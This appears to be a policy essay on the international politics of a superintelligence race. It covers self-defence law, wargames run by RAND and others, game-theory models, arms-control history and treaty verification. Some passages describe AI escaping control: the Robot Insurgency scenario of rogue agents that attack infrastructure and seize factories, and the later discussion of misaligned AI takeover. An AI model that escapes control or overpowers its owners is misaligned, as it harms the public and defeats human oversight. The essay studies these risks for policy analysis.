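The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take these words literally. Others believe that a state may also act just before an attack, and they rely on a standard that grew out of an incident in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing excessive.

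A strike on an unfinished AI project would almost certainly fail the *Caroline* test. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that expects danger next year has time to deliberate. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. In 2004 a high-level UN panel advised states that face a serious but distant threat to take their case to the Council. That would not help the United States or China against the other, because both can veto any resolution.

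Governments have tried to loosen the standard. In 2002 the United States argued that the concept of imminent threat had to change because terrorists and rogue states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. After bombing Iran in 2025, it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on whether a state would get another good chance to defend itself. He was writing about terrorists, but a lagging state could use his argument to claim that its last chance would come before the leader finished its superintelligence.

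The best legal argument for a strike is that it is a state's last chance to stop a rival, but this argument would justify too many attacks. Two countries in a close race could each make that claim, and the argument would make both attacks lawful. The attacker would also need evidence that the leading country intends an armed attack, because the right of self-defence does not allow a state to attack just because it is becoming weaker relative to a rival.

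Loss of control fits the law of self-defence even less well, because an accident is not an attack by a state. A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, necessity never excuses a breach of the most fundamental rules, which lawyers generally take to include the ban on aggression.

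Even in a lawful war, an attacker may hit a data centre only if the site contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. A site that hosts both an army's software and a hospital's records could be a lawful target, but the harm to patients would count against attacking it.

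### Whether extinction risk justifies force

Some people think the danger is too great for these rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Someone who shares that expectation can compare the developer to a driver speeding towards a crowd. The driver may mean no harm, but the crowd never agreed to the risk, and most people would accept force to stop the car.

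The comparison is persuasive only if force would reduce the danger enough. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and a strike would give researchers enough time to reduce that chance to 8 percent. The strike would save 160 million lives on average. If it also had a 5 percent chance of starting a war that killed two billion, it would cause 100 million deaths on average and still seem worthwhile. But if the extra time reduced the risk only to 9 percent, the strike would save 80 million lives on average and do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to tell a reduction of one percentage point from two.

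Someone who also counts the people who would never be born would give extinction far more weight and might favour a strike for a much smaller reduction in risk. The weakness of this view is that a guess could be enough to justify almost any war.

Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A company that trains a model to sell to offices meets at most the last condition. David Luban adds in *Preventive War* (2004) that a general permission to attack growing threats would make war much more common, because rivals can nearly always see such a threat in each other. Attacking a nuclear power also puts third countries at risk without their consent, which is the same objection raised against reckless AI developers.

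Another test of whether an attacker believes its own argument is whether it stops its own AI project. A government that bombs a rival's project to save humanity but continues its own has removed only one source of danger, and may run its own project more recklessly as a result. It can much more plausibly claim to be defending itself than to be defending everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this objection because the ban would also bind the countries that enforced it.

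## How officials respond in simulated crises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's superintelligence project, bargain over it or leave it alone. The closest evidence of how officials would decide comes from exercises in which current and former officials, often with analysts, work through a fictional crisis.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has used its "Day After" method for decades, first in studies of nuclear proliferation and related problems. In 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, it ran an information warfare exercise six times, based on an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States.

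*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the current series, Day After AGI. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options from their fictional staff and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again.

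RAND chose to simulate crises because it expects AGI's effects to be too uncertain for Washington to deal with mainly in advance. The exercises are meant to show what officials would need to know, and which abilities and plans they would wish they had. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The newest report (Sytsma 2026, in *Infinite Potential*) covers 26 games about economic disruption.

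### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

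Players had to judge whether to believe either claim, since a Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year might fail and a company asking for help has a reason to exaggerate. They wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI for itself, at home and abroad. This fits Sarah Kreps's worry about the ambiguous period before AGI arrives (Kreps and colleagues).

They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Such help would make the labs more capable but also give any spy inside them more to steal.

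Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. How much time players thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Two people could read the same briefing and reach very different estimates of the time left if one pictured AGI as a competent office worker and the other as a system that designs its own successor.

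This finding agrees with RAND's study of preventive attack but supports only part of it, because the aggressive options included accelerating American projects, which is much less aggressive than bombing Chinese ones. It is also unclear whether believing in a first-mover advantage led participants to choose those options, since people who already want to confront China may find such an advantage easier to believe in. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect the advantage to last and the other half that experts expect it to fade.

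The scenario also provides little information about the problem a laggard faces. By the second turn, an American company may already have AGI, so the players are advising a possible monopolist. According to the same study, a monopolist is more likely to attack than a laggard is.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. It begins with a huge cyberattack on American drones, robots, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

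In the first turn, each group's response depended on whom it blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Essential partner |

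The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attacks could drive away the partner it needed most. Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

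These reactions suggest a risk for MAIM, which relies on rivals recognising that limited sabotage is limited. The comparison is imperfect, because an attack that kills 26 people is much worse than a spoiled training run. Still, players were prepared to treat a cyberattack as an act of war if they could attribute it to China, though at that point they had no proof of who was responsible.

Once they knew about the rogue agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel set up before any such crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country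 would need for its recovery.

The disaster made players want to talk to China, but it also gave some of them a new reason to build AI. In every group, some argued that the country would probably need AI to defend itself against such attacks, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. These reactions only partly support the hope, sometimes held by advocates of a slowdown, that a frightening accident will bring governments together.

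### Games with states and firms

In the RAND scenarios described so far, all the players are on the American side, and China appears only in the briefings. In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, teams play rival governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Its evidence is what the three senior facilitators recalled when an expert in structured interviewing questioned them.

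Copying was among the most common countermeasures. Teams regularly stole rivals' model weights or algorithmic secrets, as one would expect if theft takes few resources and does not start a war. Companies raced one another and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly, and American elections interrupted long-term plans.

The companies usually sided with their own governments, which left an American bloc facing a Chinese one. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their AI. This is the clearest support for the theory of preventive war in any of these exercises. Teams also sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. This disrupted chip supplies, which slowed AI development but did not stop it, much as the analysis of strikes on computing power would predict.

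The games fit less well with the idea that one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, so there were several winners. This might mean that leads are hard to keep when everyone is stealing from everyone else, but it may also result from the rules. If a game advances in turns, two teams that finish in the same turn count as equal, even if one would have been months ahead in reality, and those months could be decisive during a recursion.

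Good outcomes in the simulations almost always required cooperation, which was hard to get. It usually came only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies (easier in China) or forming partnerships with them (easier in the United States). Agreements to slow down and focus on safety did not end mistrust, and deception was common. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models the race formally, similarly finds that rivals settle into sabotaging each other, but that shared risks leave room for cooperation.

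Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war between the countries involved. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now consider it critical that any settlement guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, which is close to Patell and Guest's argument that laggards most fear being trampled. The facilitators acknowledge that such agreements are difficult to write and that few people have studied them.

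AI companies have begun to hold their own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that they were preparing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The companies are preparing for public anger as much as for the attack itself, so the exercises are better evidence of what they fear from voters and legislators than of how they would treat a rival close to superintelligence.

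### How much the exercises prove

In September 1964, McGeorge Bundy took part in the White House debate about attacking China's nuclear sites and in Sigma II, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. In the game, bombing did not make North Vietnam back down. Six months later the United States began a long bombing campaign, which failed in much the same way. Officials may still adopt a policy after taking part in an exercise that shows how it might go wrong.

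The AI exercises have more basic limits. Their samples are small, and many players have never held the jobs they act out. Of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Nine of the 12 people in the third group were junior analysts, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of ten exercises on biological threats, with 119 participants. But players in the same room influence one another, so ten exercises are closer to ten observations than to 119.

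All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China. Even if only half of all such groups would want one, there would be about a one-in-sixteen chance that all four did. The result is suggestive, but less persuasive because the groups were not a random sample of American officials. RAND mainly invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in the subject. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many to do, are less likely to accept an invitation to spend two hours on it. The exercises may therefore overstate how seriously a typical cabinet would take the first warning.

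Elected politicians are also mostly missing, though they would make the final decision. In one exception, a July 2026 exercise at the think tank CSIS, members of Congress considered responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

Exercises outside the United States have mostly involved its allies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. These exercises help show how middle powers think, but they can't show how Beijing would respond.

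Westerners playing China in a simulation cannot reliably show how Chinese officials would respond. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players struggled to switch between portraying a Democratic and a Republican president. They also found that China, as played, was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risks. This may reflect how China would behave or only how the players imagined it.

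The designers decide a good deal in advance. RAND's team built Robot Insurgency around a loss of control, so the fact that rogue agents appeared in every run is not evidence of how likely they are. Players also received confirmation of the culprit after a week, which real officials might never get. Both a list of staff options and a facilitator who chairs the meeting can steer the discussion towards the listed options. Afterwards, RAND's analysts decide from the notes which issues the choices depended on. The evidence from Intelligence Rising comes from the people who ran the games, and one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

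Nobody dies if the players in a simulated crisis are wrong, which could bias the results in either direction. A player can recommend a confrontation with China without fearing for their family, which should make exercises more warlike than reality. But players are also spared the exhaustion, public anger and personal humiliation that might lead a real president to lash out.

Vivid scenarios can also mislead an audience. Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that cybersecurity debates have followed the same pattern for thirty years, in which serious people rehearse a catastrophe and journalists then treat the rehearsal as evidence that the catastrophe is coming. If officials came to believe in an irreversible first-mover advantage because so many scenarios included one, the exercises could encourage the aggressive responses they were meant to study.

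Exercises are better at revealing what officials don't know than at predicting what they will do. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly trace the attack. If those players agreed on a response, investing in better attribution would look worthwhile. If they still disagreed, the dispute would probably be about China or about how much risk to accept, and more intelligence would not settle it.

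## Racing to build it first or agreeing that nobody does

The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about whether to speed up American AI or seek an understanding with Beijing. In a simple game-theory model, either choice can be rational, depending on how much harm a state expects from a superintelligence that escapes control and whether it trusts its rival to hold back.

### One game with two answers

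Suppose two equally capable states can each race to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If the system escapes control, each state loses 90. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives a state's average payoff for two values of p, the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it.

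| What the two states do | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| This state pauses while its rival races | −14 | −26 |

Racing alone at 5 percent, for example, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.

At 5 percent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whether its rival pauses (5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14), so both race and get −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. At 20 percent, mutual pause is stable because a state that races alone gets −10 instead of 0. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that pauses alone gets −26 instead of −18. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

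A worse catastrophe has the same effect as a more likely one. If p stays at 5 percent but the loss rises from 90 to 250, racing alone is worth −3 and mutual pause becomes stable. Mutual pause is stable when p is larger than the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. With the original loss of 90, that threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10 percent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses much the same model and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 1 percent would be enough. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing in their lifetime might value winning far more, and would then hold back only at a higher risk.

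The fear of losing to a rival does not change this threshold, but it does change how much a state must trust its rival before pausing. At p = 12 percent, a state should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below about 19 percent. At p = 20 percent, that limit rises to 56 percent. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, the limits would fall to about 10 and 38 percent.

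### What the published models assume

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, give two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI. It receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Both countries will accelerate if

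(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. The countries are therefore trapped in a race if c is 10, but can hold back together if c is 40. The study supports slowing down more than a ban, because it gives neither country the option of not building AGI.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. With c = 10, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds only if careful development yields about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be 14. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems far off.

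Root is less hopeful about repeated play. Root's model starts as a one-round game in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

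#### When one state is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can start with a lead and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If neither state leads, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible, a mutual pause is stable in the model once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if its rival races. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

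A large lead changes this. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then pauses, whatever its rival does, once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, but the laggard keeps racing until it is 3.6 times as bad. By cutting corners while the leader is careful, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

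A laggard may behave this way less often than their model suggests. In the model, a pause makes development safe but doesn't prevent it, so if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, probably the leader. A lasting agreement that nobody builds it could be a much better deal for the laggard.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so public concern has not always led to lasting policy.

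#### Deploying too early

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* studies a race that is already under way and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. If the winner takes everything, a state will deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than 1.25. But after counting its own expected loss from a catastrophe, the state loses on average unless the prize is worth more than 26.25. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Counting both states' losses raises the threshold to 51.25, so even a state that waited for a prize worth 26.25 would deploy too early for the world.

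If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the value at which deployment makes sense for the state would rise from 26.25 to about 251, but the state would still deploy at 1.25. Greater danger widens the suicide region but does not slow deployment, because a state that waits will suffer the same catastrophe when its rival deploys. The loss therefore cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting.

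The same cancellation occurs in the simple table. When the rival is racing and p is 20 percent, racing beats pausing by 8 (−18 against −26), and the margin would still be 8 if the loss from catastrophe were 900. The models therefore differ less in their mathematics than in whether a state can still expect its rival to stop. The suicide region describes two governments well only if they have given up on an agreement.

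The paper adds a "saviour premium" for a state that considers itself safer than its rival. Suppose the state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, deploying first instead of letting the rival do so reduces the expected loss by 10. The people who most fear a catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy. The paper cites Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning.

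Sharing the benefits of winning would reduce the pressure to deploy. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of the benefits to bring deployment back to the socially best threshold. A leader that expected to win would consider that a very large share to give up, and the laggard would have reason to doubt that the leader would hand it over, because of the commitment problem.

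### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing, which it argues against. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think an authoritarian government with such an advantage could abolish free elections and make its rule permanent. They also believe that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. If all this is true, a democratic government that pauses puts its citizens' freedom at risk, because it has little reason to trust its rival to hold back.

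Delay also has drawbacks. AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so every year of waiting would mean more deaths. A pause might not help safety research much, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying it, and they hope to use it as a research assistant. Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed that a country with a long lead use part of it to work on safety. A country twelve months ahead could stop for six and still be ahead, while a country in second place would fall further behind if it stopped.

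Supporters of racing also doubt that anyone would obey a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. About four weeks earlier, Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, cited Alibaba's plan to argue that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

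Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, admit that it can be rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers domination by China as bad as a loss of control. Building is then the safer choice, because it halves the chance of disaster.

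### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman answer that racing is self-defeating if the assumptions behind it are true. They call this the Manhattan trap, after the American project that built the atomic bomb. A superintelligence that could defeat any army would give rivals a strong motive to attack before it was finished. The racing state could avoid that danger in only three ways, and each of them undermines the case for racing:

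- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, so it has no need to race.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, given the buildings, energy and people involved.
- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time to spend on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack.

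If a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be worse and more likely. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower its owner's. To get so far ahead of everyone else's AI, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the racing state avoided war and kept control of its system, a few people would have enormous power over everyone else in the country.

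Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that disaster could come in several largely independent ways: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by the people who control it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, or a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Someone who finds a robot takeover absurd still has to consider the others. Some of these dangers would also continue long after the first AGI, so winning the race would not end them.

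Their other main objection is that a state influences whether its rival races. The prisoner's dilemma treats the rival's choice as fixed, but China could start racing because the United States did. Rendall and colleagues share this worry and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which does not look like consistent racing either.

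The agreement among these critics is weaker evidence than it may seem, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, the paper by Rendall and colleagues, and the one by Roussel and colleagues. The Roussel paper also has two co-authors from the Future of Life Institute.

#### How the racers can reply

A supporter of racing who sees only a 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage may still want to be first, and may expect China to be too unsure of that advantage to start a war. This weakens the Manhattan trap argument, but it also weakens the case for racing, because if a decisive advantage is unlikely, second place is less dangerous and the loser may have time to catch up. The risk of losing control shrinks less than the benefit of winning, because an escaped system could do great harm without being able to defeat every army.

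The argument that safety research needs powerful models was stronger a few years ago. Researchers now have far more capable systems to study, and their methods for aligning and monitoring those systems are still imperfect. A pause would leave them plenty to do, although they would eventually need to test their methods on more powerful ones.

Racers can also point out that a pause will not last forever. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Countries therefore have to use a moratorium to achieve something before it fails, such as finding reliable ways to control AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could cooperate on safety research even without agreeing on limits, so that whoever built superintelligence first would know how to align it.

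The best reply from supporters of racing is that China might not stop. If China is going to race anyway, then by the cancellation argument an American pause prevents no catastrophe and gives up the chance of winning. That is a reason to find out whether China would stop. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 percent would make pausing safer than building.

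### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, from uranium mines to every dangerous plant. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. That December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and tested one in 1949.

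The order of the steps was a large part of the problem, because the laggard had to open itself to inspection while the leader kept its weapons, and then trust the leader to disarm later. An agreement to stop AI development at today's levels would pose a similar problem for China, since it would freeze an American lead. But nobody has superintelligence yet, so a leader that agreed to a ban now would lose only an expected advantage, whereas Washington in 1946 would have lost bombs it already had.

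Rendall and colleagues report that some writers want to revive Baruch's idea by giving one international organisation a monopoly on advanced AI research. They expect this plan to meet some of the same obstacles as Baruch's, and it also raises the question of who would control the organisation.

### A draft treaty and a coalition without the superpowers

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than about 16 H100 chips would have to register it. People could keep using existing AI systems.

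These limits reinforce each other because 16 H100s, at a realistic efficiency, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But better algorithms would gradually make the limit less effective. If researchers learned to do three times as much with the same computation every year, a training run at the limit could achieve 27 times as much after three years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Compliance with that restriction is much harder to check, and many scientists would regard it as censorship. MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

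Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to start a coalition without the United States and China. Its members would renounce superintelligence and promise joint trade penalties against any country that tried to build it. In the simple game, a state gains 5 by racing alone when p is 5 percent. A penalty worth 6 would turn that gain into a loss of 1 and make mutual pause stable, even if the state's leaders feared the technology no more than before.

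But the coalition's members depend on the superpowers for chips, markets and, in many cases, military protection. If each member expected others to back out, few would impose a penalty that also hurt themselves. A coalition might begin with a smaller task, such as tracking the chips its members host. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would need the members' cooperation for that anyway.

### What inspectors could and could not see

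In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientist's calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

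Inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty could look for data centres and their power supplies, which are large and visible. The treaty could also require operators to hand over records of how they used their chips. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare the chips' records with inventories and ask for access if it found discrepancies. Future chips might let inspectors verify what kind of work was done without seeing the details.

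Such an agreement would give warning of large projects but not limit them. Daley thinks it is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead would last. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to warn its rival.

Other things would be much harder to detect:

- new algorithms, which researchers can partly develop on small computers
- copies of stolen models
- training spread over many ordinary-looking sites
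- an intelligence recursion that relies heavily on running finished models.

The last item could be a serious gap. Running ten thousand copies of an AI researcher takes a great deal of computing power but doesn't count as training. An agreement that counted only training would miss much of the work that brought superintelligence closer.

Inspections that prove compliance can also expose military secrets, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman draw on their research, as does Daley. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than AI in general, because the largest projects should look different from ordinary commercial AI and states could keep them away from computers that serve the armed forces. Daley is more cautious because better AI would help inspectors both find violations and deduce secrets from the same records.

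Imperfect verification can change a state's choice. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will cheat, and inspectors would catch a cheat 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the government's estimate falls to about 17 percent (0.12 ÷ 0.72). In the simple game with p = 12 percent, the government's limit is 19 percent, so it would race without inspections but pause if inspectors found nothing.

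Katzke and Futerman's own example allows for far more doubt about whether the other state will cheat. Each state gets 10 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should pause unless it thinks the chance that the other will cheat is above 89 percent. Their confidence in imperfect verification therefore depends on how much better they expect mutual restraint to be.

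Inspections could become dangerous near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that inspections would calm both sides while superintelligence was far away. But if an inspection showed a laggard that the leader was about to succeed, the laggard might deploy its own unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. The paper recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the benefits.

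### Whether enforcement brings back the danger of war

Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because a state that prefers mutual restraint has no reason to cheat unless it thinks others are cheating. They add that the prospect of conflict may be enough to deter cheating. This is plausible while both governments fear superintelligence, but a new president or party leader might think the risk was only 2 percent and see an advantage in racing secretly.

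The simplest punishment for breaking the agreement is for the other side to resume its own project. This involves no violence, but it works only if that side can catch up, and six months of undetected recursive self-improvement could put the violator years ahead. The later the other side discovers a violation, the weaker this punishment becomes and the more tempting it is to use force.

MIRI's draft treaty would allow members to disable a dangerous project by force as a last resort. If the violator were the United States or China, using force would carry much the same danger as a strike without a treaty. A treaty would make a government less likely to attack on a guess, because both sides would have agreed in advance what counted as a violation and inspectors could supply evidence. But the government might also feel obliged to attack over a doubtful case to show that the treaty would be enforced.

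Force would be less dangerous against a small country. If the United States and China had agreed on a ban, they could ask the Security Council to authorise action against a third state, provided that Russia, Britain and France did not use their vetoes. But the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. A ban could therefore be enforceable against most of the world, but the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would be held to it only as long as both still preferred it.

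### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments have not come close to such a ban. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

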